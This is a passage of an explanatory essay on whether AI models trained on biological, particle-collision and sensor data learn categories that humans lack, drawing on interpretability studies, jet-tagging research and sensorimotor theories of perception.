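Some unannotated features represent textbook biology that the labelling method missed. Kendiukhov looked for groups of unannotated features with similar top genes and found that only 2 to 3% of the features formed such groups. The groups included genes for the ribosome, which builds proteins, and genes for assembling parts of the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

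Kendiukhov also found that between 95% and 98.5% of unannotated features become active together with annotated ones. This may be only weak evidence that they represent related biology, because the analysis divided each layer's features into just 6 to 12 large groups, which together covered at least 96% of all features. Nearly any feature would share a group with some annotated ones, which Kendiukhov acknowledges may have been almost unavoidable.

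An unannotated feature could also reflect how people collected the data. For example, if one hospital's tissue samples waited longer before processing, their cells might become stressed. A model might learn to recognise those cells, much as satellite models learned the edges of image tiles, and the resulting feature would not match any entry in a gene database.

Annotated features may also represent something unfamiliar. In the cell division example, the label accounts for 8 of the feature's 20 genes. The other 12 might be noise, or the model might be grouping all 20 for a reason that no biologist has thought of. A search for new categories should therefore include annotated features and measure how much of each one the label explains.

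If a feature also appears in retrained models and in cells from other laboratories, the next step would be an experiment whose result the known gene groups do not predict. For example, if turning down one of the 12 unexplained genes changed the activity of the other 19, the feature would have revealed a real connection between them.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In one case, researchers used a model's features to form a medical hypothesis, then tested it on other patients. When cells die, they release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Pleiades, a foundation model from the company Prima Mente, learned from human DNA, including these fragments, and from data on its *methylation*, small chemical tags on the DNA that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente used Pleiades's embeddings to train a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease in blood samples from 81 people, about half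 of whom had the disease.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company worked out what the classifier relied on. Probes showed that Pleiades's embeddings contained information about a DNA fragment's methylation and length. Goodfire then trained an SAE and estimated how much a small change in each feature would alter the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

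Length could plausibly matter because of how cells pack their DNA. The DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 bases wrap around each spool, or 167 with the stretch that links it to the next one. When a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the DNA between spools, so many fragments are about 167 bases long. A disease that changed how cells pack their DNA, or which cells die, could change the mixture of lengths.

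Goodfire tested the idea with a simple classifier that did not use Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. It repeatedly resampled the original 81 people, kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90% of the samples, and combined them in a weighted sum. A doctor could read this formula and see what it measures. Particle physicists have similarly translated what a classifier learned into quantities they already knew.

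In a second group of 25 people, the simple classifier had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). A classifier that Goodfire built in the same way from methylation alone had an AUC of 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). Combining fragment length with methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from raised the AUC to 0.84.

These intervals are wide because they are based on only 25 people. If 12 were patients and 13 were healthy, the AUC would depend on 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person. If one patient's score dropped from the highest to the lowest, 13 of those pairs would be ranked wrongly and the AUC would fall by about 0.08. The fragment-length result is probably better than chance, but the intervals overlap too much to firmly establish that length works better than methylation.

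Fragment length might also predict the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the disease. For instance, if patients' blood waited longer before processing, blood cells could burst in the tube and add longer pieces of DNA. Goodfire used rankings within each person to reduce such differences, and the result also held in a second group, so it is less likely to be an accident of the first group's samples. But the company acknowledges that length may be a proxy for some other difference between patients and healthy people.

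The classifier failed on people with Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire thinks this suggests the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. A classifier that had learned a quirk of how researchers collected the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on a Parkinson's dataset, so this result does not rule out confounding.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente developed Pleiades for clinical use, and Goodfire invites other developers of scientific models to work with it on interpreting their models. The Pleiades preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, describes the training data as proprietary, which makes the work harder for outsiders to check. But Arc Institute released Evo 2's weights, code and training data, which allowed other researchers to test both its prophage feature and its supposed tree of life.

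If the result holds up, the discovery will be the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's. Anyone can measure fragment length by counting bases, and cancer researchers already use it to look for tumours. Pleiades would have picked out a useful measurement from thousands of candidates. That would be valuable to medicine, but fragment length is not a new category, because people could already sort fragments by it and only lacked a reason to do so for Alzheimer's.

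Goodfire did find one hint of a less familiar grouping. When it plotted Pleiades's embeddings of DNA fragments, they formed a U-shaped curve ordered by length, and several lengths stood out in the shape of the curve. Some were known fragment lengths, such as 167 bases, but others were not. The unfamiliar lengths may be noise, or fragments of those lengths may have a common origin that nobody has described. Biologists could investigate by checking which cells and parts of the genome those fragments come from.

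## Models trained on particle collisions

Particle physicists have thousands of formulas for describing the debris of a collision, whereas biologists can rarely write one for what a stretch of DNA does. Physicists can therefore test whether some combination of their formulas reproduces a neural network's decisions, and so measure how much of what the network has learned they can already express.

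### Jets and how physicists describe them

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva smashes protons together. The collisions often throw out quarks and gluons, which cannot travel far alone, so each one turns into a narrow spray of particles called a *jet*. Detectors record where the particles go and how much energy they carry. Researchers may encode a jet as a list of particles or as an image, such as a 32 by 32 grid that shows how much momentum arrived in each cell. People cannot sense any of this without the detectors.

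*Jet tagging* means working out which particle started a jet. A W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force, can decay into a quark and an antiquark. If the boson is moving fast enough, the sprays of particles they produce merge into one jet with two dense clusters, or prongs. A top quark decays into a W boson and a bottom quark, which can give three prongs. An ordinary jet, from a single light quark or gluon, usually has one prong.

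Physicists summarise jets with *observables*, numbers calculated from the recorded particles. The simplest is the jet's mass, which tends to be near 80.4 GeV, the mass of a W boson, if a W produced the jet. *N-subjettiness* measures how poorly a given number of prongs fits the jet. If two prongs fit much better than one, the ratio of the two-prong value to the one-prong value is small.

*Energy correlators* are sums over pairs or larger groups of particles in a jet. Each group contributes the product of its particles' shares of the jet's momentum and the angles between them. Two particles that each carry half the momentum, at an angle of 0.4, contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If one carries 90% and the other 10%, at the same angle, they contribute only 0.036. The pair correlator is large when the momentum is split between well-separated directions. Two standard observables, C₂ and D₂, divide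 a three-particle correlator by a power of the pair correlator to pick out jets with two prongs.

*Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2021) starts with a small gap in performance that earlier researchers had found between these observables and a neural network. The study used five million simulated jets, half of them from W bosons. Mass alone separated W jets from ordinary jets with an AUC of 0.898. Six known observables together (mass, two versions each of C₂ and D₂, and an N-subjettiness ratio) reached 0.9504, and a network trained on jet images reached 0.9531. The gap is 0.0027 with an uncertainty of 0.0003, so the network was probably using information that the six observables don't capture.

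### Comparing decisions

Two classifiers can have the same AUC and still make different mistakes. Faucett and colleagues therefore introduced *average decision ordering* (ADO), the share of signal-background pairs that two classifiers put in the same order. For classifiers f and g, a W jet x and a background jet y count as agreement if

(f(x) − f(y)) × (g(x) − g(y)) > 0

An ADO of 1 means that the classifiers always agree, and 0.5 means that their orderings are unrelated. (If the result is below 0.5, the researchers subtract it from 1, because reversing one classifier's scores would turn disagreement into agreement.)

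The following scores are invented:

| Jet | Network | Known observables |
|---|---|---|
| W jet 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| W jet 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Background jet 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Background jet 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

There are four pairs of a W jet and a background jet. The network orders three of them correctly but gets W jet 2 and background jet 1 wrong. The observables also order three correctly but get W jet 2 and background jet 2 wrong, so both classifiers have an AUC of 0.75. They agree on the two pairs that include W jet 1 and disagree on the other two, so their ADO is 0.5.

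To find what the observables are missing, the researchers look only at the pairs where the two classifiers disagree. They test every candidate observable on those pairs and keep the one that agrees most often with the network. Then they retrain the combined classifier with the new observable and repeat the search if necessary. In this example, an observable with the values 3 for background jet 1, 2 for W jet 2 and 1 for background jet 2 would agree with the network on both pairs.

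That observable would also copy the network's mistake, which is intentional because some W jets look like background and even the best possible classifier would misclassify them. When the researchers instead searched for observables that corrected as many wrong pairs as possible, the AUC never rose above 0.951.

### The overlooked observable

The candidates were *energy flow polynomials*, a large family of formulas that generalise the energy correlators. Each formula specifies how many particles to take at a time and which angles between them to multiply. It also raises the momentum shares to a power κ and the angles to a power β. The researchers combined 509 patterns of particles and angles with five values of κ and three of β, which gave 7,635 formulas, or 7,545 after removing duplicates.

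The best match was

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

where z is a particle's share of the momentum, θ is the angle between two particles, and the sum covers every choice of four particles. A term is zero unless a, b and c lie in three different directions, so the observable detects departures from a clean two-prong pattern. Squaring the momentum shares gives energetic particles more weight. In the earlier example, an even split contributed 2.8 times as much as a 90:10 split, and squaring the shares would raise that to 7.7 times.

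Adding this observable to the six raised the AUC to 0.9528, which matches the network's within the uncertainty. Physicists had probably overlooked it because they prefer formulas with κ = 1. Such formulas are easier to calculate from theory because their values hardly change if a very faint particle appears or if one particle splits into two parallel ones. The best candidate with κ = 1 ranked 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507.

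The third-ranked candidate, the number of particles in the jet, also closed the gap, raising the AUC to 0.9525. Physicists already used this count to tell quark jets from gluon jets. The researchers suggest that the new observable describes W jets better while the particle count describes the background better, and that either improvement has much the same effect on the decisions.

They also repeated the search starting with only the jet's mass and momentum, without the other known observables. Seven energy flow polynomials were enough to match the network, and the first three all had a κ other than 1. Physicists could apparently have developed quite different observables that worked as well as the ones they have. But only a fifth of the formulas on the list had κ = 1, so the search may have picked three with other values partly by chance.

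### The remaining 3%

The classifier with seven observables still ordered about 3% of pairs differently from the network. Faucett and colleagues take this to mean that the observables fail to capture some of the network's information. But adding the seventh observable made the classifier as accurate as the network while the ADO, the share of pairs that the two order the same way, stayed at 0.971.

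Some disagreement would be likely even if the network had no extra information. A classifier with 488 inputs, nearly all of them energy flow polynomials, had an AUC of 0.9535, slightly above the network's, and still disagreed with it on 2.2% of pairs. Many of these pairs may be near ties, which small random differences in training could reverse.

A useful baseline would be the ADO between two copies of the image network trained from different random starts. If they also disagreed on 3% of pairs, little would be left to explain. If they agreed on nearly all pairs, the network would be consistently using something that the seven observables lack. Even then, a longer formula might capture it, so the remaining disagreement would not be evidence of an untranslatable concept.

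The overlooked observable is closer to a new category, since nobody had used it to sort jets. But it helps separate W jets from ordinary jets, a distinction that came from human labels. The search also compared only the classifiers' outputs, so it doesn't show that the network calculates anything like this formula.

### Inside networks that recognise top quarks

More recent studies have examined how the networks work internally. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small Particle Transformer, a network that takes a list of particles and compares them in pairs, to tell top-quark jets from ordinary ones. Its 16 *attention heads* make the comparisons, determining how much each particle's representation draws on each of the others. The researchers looked for a *circuit*, a small set of components that accounts for most of the network's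 performance.

Switching off all but six heads lowered the AUC from 0.9793 to 0.9527, so the six-head circuit kept 97.3% of the original score. That percentage overstates how much performance remained, because guessing would already score 0.5. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order more than doubled, from 2.1% to 4.7%. The circuit isn't unique, since 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well.

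Rai and Ganguly also trained probes to read known observables from the network's embeddings, and scored each probe by R², the share of an observable's variation that it explains. The probes reached an R² of 0.945 for C₂, which measures two-prong structure, but only 0.804 for the best three-prong observable, even though top jets have three prongs. The researchers concluded that the network mainly detects the W boson inside the top jet, which is easier than recognising all three prongs. Consistent with this, several attention heads attended most to pairs of particles with a high combined mass, as a decaying W would produce.

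The probe results are weaker evidence for this strategy than they seem. The gap between the results for the two observables was about 0.30 before the first attention layer and never more than 0.19 afterwards, so two-prong structure may just be easier to read from the input. Four of the six heads also distinguished top jets from ordinary jets more by three-particle than by two-particle structure. Rai and Ganguly think these heads use three-prong patterns to select particles but pass on mostly two-prong information. Either way, physicists already have names for both kinds of structure.

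In *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) probed five top-quark taggers. All five represented jet mass and the separate N-subjettiness values well, but represented the ratios that physicists calculate from those values much less well. They also trained three copies of one network and removed the same group of internal channels from each. The AUC fell by about 0.22, 0.24 and 0.81, although the intact copies were almost equally accurate. A description of how one copy works may therefore not apply to another.

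*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (Patel and Ganguly, 2026) contains the most explicit suggestion of something new. Patel and Ganguly compared three taggers using three methods that estimate which parts of a jet matter most to a network's decision. They described each jet as a series of splittings, in which one particle becomes two, and averaged properties such as mass over the splittings, giving more weight to the important ones. Then they tested how these averages varied with known observables. The patterns mostly matched theory. For example, the direction of a splitting around the jet's axis hardly mattered, as physicists would expect from the symmetry of the process.

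When Patel and Ganguly applied the GradCAM method to a Particle Transformer, C₂ in ordinary jets had a correlation of 0.50 with the average mass of the splittings and −0.45 with how evenly the splittings shared momentum. This pattern had no standard counterpart, and they call it a candidate for a new observable. The candidate is tentative because the pattern appeared with one network and one method, among many correlations. C₂ depends on momentum and angle, so it might have a similar correlation with an average that gave every splitting equal weight. Calculating that average would be a simple first check.

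### A translation that stayed incomplete

Energy flow polynomials do not always capture what a network uses. In *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets*, Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson (2022) applied the same search to hypothetical jets in which some particles are dark matter and leave no trace in the detector. They simulated six versions, which differed in how the jets formed and how many particles were invisible.

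The gap was largest in the version with 60% of the particles invisible. A network that received the particles directly had an AUC of 0.776, while a classifier that used 15 standard observables had 0.736. Adding the best energy flow polynomial raised the classifier's AUC only to 0.747. Much of the missing information seemed to come from faint particles, because the gap shrank to 0.021 when the researchers discarded more of them. After they then added 200 energy flow polynomials, one at a time, a gap of 0.010 remained.

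These jets contained about 60 particles on average after the faint ones were removed, and the network received three numbers for each particle, or roughly 180 per jet. The 200 observables were meant to summarise these numbers but outnumbered them, so by that standard the translation failed.

Part of the failure may come from the search method, which adds one formula at a time. It can therefore miss formulas that work only in combination, and it cannot find a ratio such as C₂ unless someone puts it on the list. Faucett and colleagues think more complex observables might capture the missing information. Their result shows that one human vocabulary was inadequate for these jets, not that every possible vocabulary would be.

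*Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction* (2025) reports a similar limit inside trained networks. Energy flow polynomials explained 97% of the variation along the main axis of one network's embeddings. Elsewhere, they did not explain a significant part of the variation along the lesser axes. The unexplained variation could be noise, but it would be a sensible place to look for unfamiliar groupings.

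### What simulated training data settles in advance

The W, top-quark and semi-visible jets in these experiments were all simulated. Researchers use simulated jets because a simulation records which particle started each jet, a label that real jets lack. One program calculates the collision from the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, or from a proposed extension of it. Another turns quarks and gluons into sprays of particles, and a third imitates the detector.

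A network trained this way cannot discover a particle or force that the programs leave out. Its labels also come from human theory, so it is unsurprising that it learns to separate W bosons from other jets and that its embeddings contain information about mass and prongs.

But the programs don't specify every concept a network could use. The rules of chess don't include forks or pins, yet players and chess programs can find both by playing. Similarly, a jet simulation has rules for individual particles but no list of useful observables. The four-particle formula followed from those rules, although nobody had written it into the program.

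Simulations can also create patterns that look like discoveries. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out that models of how quarks and gluons turn into detectable particles contain parameters that nobody can derive from basic theory. A network might learn a quirk of these models. Patel and Ganguly therefore recommend comparing jets from two simulation programs, Pythia and Herwig. A feature that appeared in jets from only one program would probably be an artefact.

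### Learning from real collisions

Physicists can also train classifiers on real collisions without labelling them. They compare two samples that contain different, unknown proportions of a possible signal. Let r be how many times more common a certain kind of event is in the signal than in the background. If the signal makes up a fraction f₁ of sample 1 and f₂ of sample 2, that kind of event is more common in sample 1 by a factor of

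(f₁r + 1 − f₁) / (f₂r + 1 − f₂)

If sample 1 is 10% signal and sample 2 has none, an event that is r times as probable under signal as under background is 0.1r + 0.9 times as probable in sample 1 as in sample 2. This factor is 1 when r = 1 and 2 when r = 11. Because it rises with r, a classifier that learns to tell the samples apart also learns to rank signal above background. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection with event-level variables* (2025) explains that the best possible classifier of this kind ranks events as well as one trained with perfect labels. The method works only if the background is the same in both samples.

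Finding a suitable comparison sample may involve simulation again. ATLAS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose experiments, used two strategies in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025). One built the comparison sample from real events with a slightly different combined jet mass, while the other used simulated events corrected to match real ones.

CMS, the other large experiment, has used five anomaly-detection methods to search for pairs of jets with an unusual internal structure. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that anomaly detection recovered the top quark from real data without labels. This is good evidence that a classifier can find a real kind of particle without first learning it from a simulation. But physicists already knew about the top quark, and the LHC has not yet produced a clear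 signal of physics beyond the Standard Model.

People's choices still influence what these searches can find. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025) notes that the classifier in an early search used only two numbers for each event, the masses of the two jets. CMS also runs two algorithms that select unusual collisions as they happen, and they selected more than four billion in 2024. These events may have nothing in common except being unusual, so they don't yet form a category.

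The best place to look for a new category may be a model trained on real jets. In *Aspen Open Jets*, Amram, Anzalone and colleagues (2024) trained a foundation model on about 178 million jets that CMS recorded in 2016. This training made the model better at generating simulated top-quark and ordinary jets, so what it learned was useful beyond the original data. Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on the model's embeddings and use the search through energy flow polynomials to see which features physicists can already express. They would first have to rule out detector faults as the source of any unfamiliar feature, since neural networks can pick up such faults and CMS already uses them to do so.

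## Perception without action in models trained on recordings

Bats, electric fish and people wearing compass belts learn how their own movements change what they sense. The satellite, DNA and jet models can't do this because they are *passively trained models*, which learn from recordings and never choose what to sense or do. Beginners in Bach-y-Rita's chair could hardly tell a circle from a square until they steered the camera themselves. If perception generally depends this much on movement, a passively trained model may lack categories that any moving animal has, however good its instruments are.

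### Two accounts of what movement contributes

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argued that seeing is a way of exploring the world, and that an internal picture in the brain cannot explain it. On this theory, to see is to have mastered *sensorimotor contingencies*, the laws governing how sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. When you walk forward, the image on your retina expands, and when you blink, it goes blank. Neither happens with sound, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. These laws make seeing different from hearing, according to the theory, because nothing about the nerve signals themselves marks them as visual or auditory.

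O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has mixed up its cables. The lights and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can work out which light belongs to which sensor by pressing buttons and watching what changes.

Some of these laws hold however the sensors are wired. When an eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps falling on the same receptors, so the input stays the same until the eye moves off the line. This would still be true if the optic nerve were scrambled, so a perceiver could discover straightness without knowing anything about its own eye.

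The psychologist James Gibson also connected perception with movement, but for a different reason. In his ecological theory, the light that reaches a moving observer contains *invariants*, patterns that stay constant while the rest of the image changes. Mossio and Taraborelli (2008), in *Action-Dependent Perceptual Invariants*, give the example of the cross ratio, which indicates that something is rigid. For four points A, B, C and D in a row, it is

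(AD × BC) / (AC × BD)

where AD is the distance between A and D, and so on. Suppose that four fence posts stand one metre apart in a line leading away from a camera, with the nearest one metre away. The foot of each post appears below the horizon by an amount proportional to 1 divided by its distance, so in a print of the right size the feet might be 12, 6, 4 and 3 centimetres below it. The cross ratio is (9 × 2)/(8 × 3), or 0.75. If the camera moves back a metre, the feet appear at 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 centimetres, and the ratio is (3.6 × 1)/(3 × 1.6), which is again 0.75. It would usually change if one of the posts moved along the line.

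Gibson thought that animals use invariants to perceive *affordances*, or what their surroundings offer them. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, he wrote that a surface affords sitting if it is level, flat, extended, rigid and about knee-high. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the affordance depends on the body as well as the surface.

Mossio and Taraborelli found an important difference between the ecological and sensorimotor theories, which sound alike and which people often treat as one. An ecological invariant requires the image to change in a certain way, whichever movement causes the change, while a sensorimotor invariant belongs to a specific movement. In a follow-up, *On the relation between the enactive and the sensorimotor approach to perception*, they trace this to a deeper disagreement, because Gibson's followers regard information as already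 in the environment for an animal to pick up. Read and Szokolszky think the ecological approach cannot be reconciled with enactivism, a broader school close to sensorimotor theory.

On Gibson's theory, a model trained on video from the front of a train could learn which things are rigid, which are nearer and where the train is heading, because the video contains the necessary changes in the image. Affordances would be harder to learn because they depend on the perceiver's body, and the model has none. It could learn which surfaces people sit on, but not which ones it could sit on itself.

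A strict sensorimotor theorist would say that the model perceives nothing, because it makes no movements whose effects it could master. A more moderate one would say only that the model will struggle to separate changes caused by the train's movement from changes in the scene. To test this, researchers could train two learners on identical images but give only one a record of the movements that produced the images. If Gibson is right, both should learn much the same about the scene's layout, but if the moderate sensorimotor theorist is right, the learner with the record should do much better.

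### Held and Hein's kittens

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other through equivalent movements, so both had much the same visual input. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so.

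In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried had discouraged those kittens from reacting to what they saw. They let each kitten walk with only one eye open and ride with only the other open. Each kitten passed the cliff test when using the eye it had walked with and failed when using the other. A general reluctance to react would have affected both eyes.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the carried kittens hadn't been paying attention. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less reason to pay attention did not. Attention might also explain the result with separate eyes, since a kitten that wasn't paying attention while being carried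 would learn little through whichever eye was open.

Experiments on adults followed a similar course. Held and Hein had people look at their own hand through a prism that shifted the view sideways. People learned to compensate if they moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter moved it. Other researchers then found adaptation with passive movement, and even with no movement at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that moving the hand oneself helps but is not essential.

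Commands to the muscles seem to affect perception in some cases. In 2003 Mark Wexler found that people perceived ambiguous moving patterns differently when they moved their own heads than when someone else moved them, even though the images on the retina were the same.

The carried kittens are an imperfect comparison for a passively trained model because they could still move their eyes and choose what to attend to, whereas the model cannot choose what it receives from the recording. However, a model does not need anything like the toy cars that researchers used to keep kittens interested.

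### Working out space from movement

The mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed that people learn about space through changes they can undo by moving. If a red ball moves a metre to the left, its image on your retina changes, but you can restore the image by moving a metre to the left too. If the ball turns green, no movement will make it look red again.

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this idea into a method for finding how many dimensions space has. They gave a simulated organism unlabelled inputs and outputs, with no information about its body or its surroundings. It counts the independent ways in which its inputs can vary when only its body moves (m), when only the environment moves (e), and when both move (b). If the body and the environment never had the same effect on the inputs, b would equal m + e. But m + e counts any shared effects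 twice, so the number of shared effects is

d = m + e − b

These are the changes that the organism can compensate for.

Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, describe a simple case in which a simulated head and each of its two eyes can turn about three axes. The agent can therefore move in 9 independent ways (m = 9). Three lights each move in two directions over a sphere around the head, so the environment can change in 6 (e = 6). When everything moves, the inputs vary in only 12 independent ways, so 9 + 6 − 12 = 3 of the changes can be produced by either the agent or the lights. These three are rotations of the whole scene, which the head can cancel by turning with it.

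In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied the method to a virtual rat with eyes, ears and whiskers. They mixed its 90 sensory signals at random into 300 inputs. The rat's movements could change these inputs in 14 ways, the movements of nine lights in three dimensions could change them in 27, and both together could change them in 35. This gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct number for a rigid object in ordinary space, which can move in three directions and turn about three axes. The algorithm had no information about which inputs were visual and which came from the whiskers.

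The method is less practical than these sums suggest. In Laflaquière's simulation, it worked well for movements of a millionth of a degree but got worse as the movements became larger. A technique designed for larger movements did not get worse with size, but it never got m or b right. The researchers thought this was because the agent's movements changed its inputs much more in some directions than in others. They had the agent adjust its movements to even this out, which a model that learns from a recording cannot do.

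A recording of the inputs alone also reveals only b. If b is 12, the true sum might be 9 + 6 − 3 or 8 + 4 − 0, the second of which has no shared changes. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that a robot cannot derive space from its outward-facing senses alone, because their input depends so much on what is in front of them. The robot also has to know how its motor commands change that input.

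This supports sensorimotor theory, at least for a learner that starts with no assumptions. But the learner only needs to know about movements, not choose them. The virtual rat moved at random. A second program could have done the same calculation from a recording of the rat's commands and inputs, as long as the recording included periods when only the rat moved and periods when only the lights moved.

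In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2016) acknowledge that an agent that starts with some knowledge of space might be able to reconstruct space without acting. Engineers usually give video models this kind of knowledge by supplying the pixels in their correct positions on a grid.

Terekhov and O'Regan also found that an agent's movements can affect its categories. They simulated an agent with a retina that could slide in two directions but not rotate. The agent could compensate for a change in an object's position but not in its orientation. It therefore grouped orientation with shape and colour, whereas people group it with position.

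They also described an agent in a world made only of sounds, where a shift in pitch plays the role of a movement through space. The concept is familiar to musicians, who often shift tunes up or down in pitch and call it transposition.

### From passive learners to robots

In early comparisons, artificial agents that acted seemed to learn better than passive ones. In 2021 Viviane Clay and colleagues trained an agent to find its way through a simulated building, and trained other networks on images of the same scenes without letting them act. The agent's embeddings had fewer units active at a time and represented things that mattered for its actions, such as doors. But the agent also learned from rewards, which gave it a different training objective. Two networks trained on the same photographs for different tasks can develop different colour categories, so the objective may explain this result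 better than movement does.

Georg Ostrovski and two colleagues built a closer equivalent of the carousel in the same year. They trained pairs of agents on video games, with the same objective and the same stream of experience, but let only one agent in each pair choose the moves. The passive agent usually played much worse. It could overestimate a move that its partner rarely made, and it could never try that move and correct the mistake. It played considerably better when even a small part of its training data came from its own play.

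In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models trained passively can learn to discover causal links if the recordings show them how to investigate. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When the trained agents were free to act, they experimented too, and they discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in their training data. The agents still depended on the expert's actions in the recordings and on being able to act themselves when tested.

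Since then, video models have shown how much a system can learn before it controls anything. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of anyone's motor commands. The team then trained a second network, which used the first one's embeddings, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. People had operated the arm, so the model chose no movements during training. Given a picture of the goal, the system could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts.

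V-JEPA 2 was sensitive to the position of the camera. It had to infer from the image how the arm's directions of movement corresponded to directions in the picture, and the team tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. A person could move the arm a little and watch what happened, as O'Regan and Noë's engineers do with their buttons.

NVIDIA's DreamZero, from February 2026, started as a video generation model and then learned to predict a robot's movements along with the images. After training on one robot, it adapted to a different one with about 30 minutes of new data.

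These results fit Gibson's theory better than strict sensorimotor theory. Video alone seems to teach a model so much about how objects look and move that it needs relatively little data about commands. By contrast, passive experience apparently held back the kittens that Hein and colleagues studied, or at least didn't help them. Once allowed to walk, kittens that had been carried took longer to learn a simple visual skill than kittens that had always walked.

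A defender of sensorimotor theory could reply that V-JEPA 2 perceived nothing until it controlled an arm. That may be true if perceiving means having an experience, but it doesn't explain how the model learned so much before then that was useful for action. The milder version of the theory fits the evidence better, because both models needed some data linking movements to images before they could control a robot.

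Internet video is also full of human action. People walk towards things they want to film, follow them with the camera and pick them up. Their movements give the footage much of the structure that a moving perceiver would experience, even though the video doesn't include the motor commands behind them. Most non-human data lacks this advantage. Satellites follow their orbits and seismometers stay in place regardless of what they record.

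### Sensor streams

A sensor's readings depend on the source, such as a heart or an earthquake, on the sensor itself, and on its recording schedule. A model trained passively on these readings receives the effects of all three mixed together, much as a recording of an organism's inputs doesn't separate their causes. The model can do well on its training task by learning about any of the three.

Google's wearable model LSM-2 (2025) learned from 40 million hours of data from smartwatches and fitness trackers, including heart rate, movement and skin temperature. It learned by filling in parts of the data that the researchers had hidden. All 1.6 million day-long recordings already had gaps, since people take their watches off to charge them and the devices switch off some sensors to save power.

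These gaps contain information about the wearer. Someone who charges a watch every night has a gap every night, and may differ in age, habits or health from someone who sleeps with it on. When training LSM-2, the researchers hid some of the readings and marked both these and the natural gaps as missing. They scored the model only on the readings they had hidden, whose true values are known. The model is therefore not trained to invent readings for the natural gaps, though it may still learn from where they fall.

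LSM-2 probably did learn something about the body. Its accuracy at predicting high blood pressure fell particularly sharply when researchers removed the night-time signals, which makes medical sense because blood pressure at night is a useful sign of the condition. But the night-time data also shows who wears a watch to bed. To test how much this matters, researchers could train a classifier only on the timing of the gaps in the data. If it predicted high blood pressure nearly as well as LSM-2, the times when people wear the watch would explain most of the result.

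Watch data has an advantage over many other sensor streams because it records both the wearer's movements and their effects. A model could learn from it that heart rate rises during a run and falls afterwards. The movement data is a rough substitute for the motor commands that Philipona's method needs, although those commands come from the wearer, not the model.

Earthquake recordings have a similar problem with timing. SeisLM, a model from 2024, learned from unlabelled seismic recordings, and its developers then trained it for several tasks, including telling foreshocks from aftershocks in recordings from around the large earthquake near Norcia, Italy, in October 2016. Success could mean that the main shock changed the fault in a way that affects later, smaller earthquakes.

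Every foreshock came before the main shock and every aftershock came after it, so anything else that changed over those months could also help the model tell them apart, such as the weather, background noise from roads or the condition of the instrument. A good control would be to give the model stretches of recording with no earthquake in them. If it could still tell which ones came from before the main shock, it might be using changes at the station or in the season rather than in the fault.

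Moving animals can separate such causes by changing one and leaving the others alone, but people have to do this for a fixed instrument. A technician can send a known electrical pulse through a seismometer and see how it responds when the ground is still. A technician can also put two different seismometers side by side. Both record the same ground movement, so any difference between the recordings must come from the instruments. A volunteer could wear a different brand of watch on each wrist for the same reason. A model trained on pairs of recordings like these could learn which features belong to the source without moving.

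No one has shown that LSM-2 or SeisLM has learned a new category. Their published tests mostly concern things that doctors and seismologists already had names for, such as high blood pressure and aftershocks.

### Whether a model without effectors has an Umwelt

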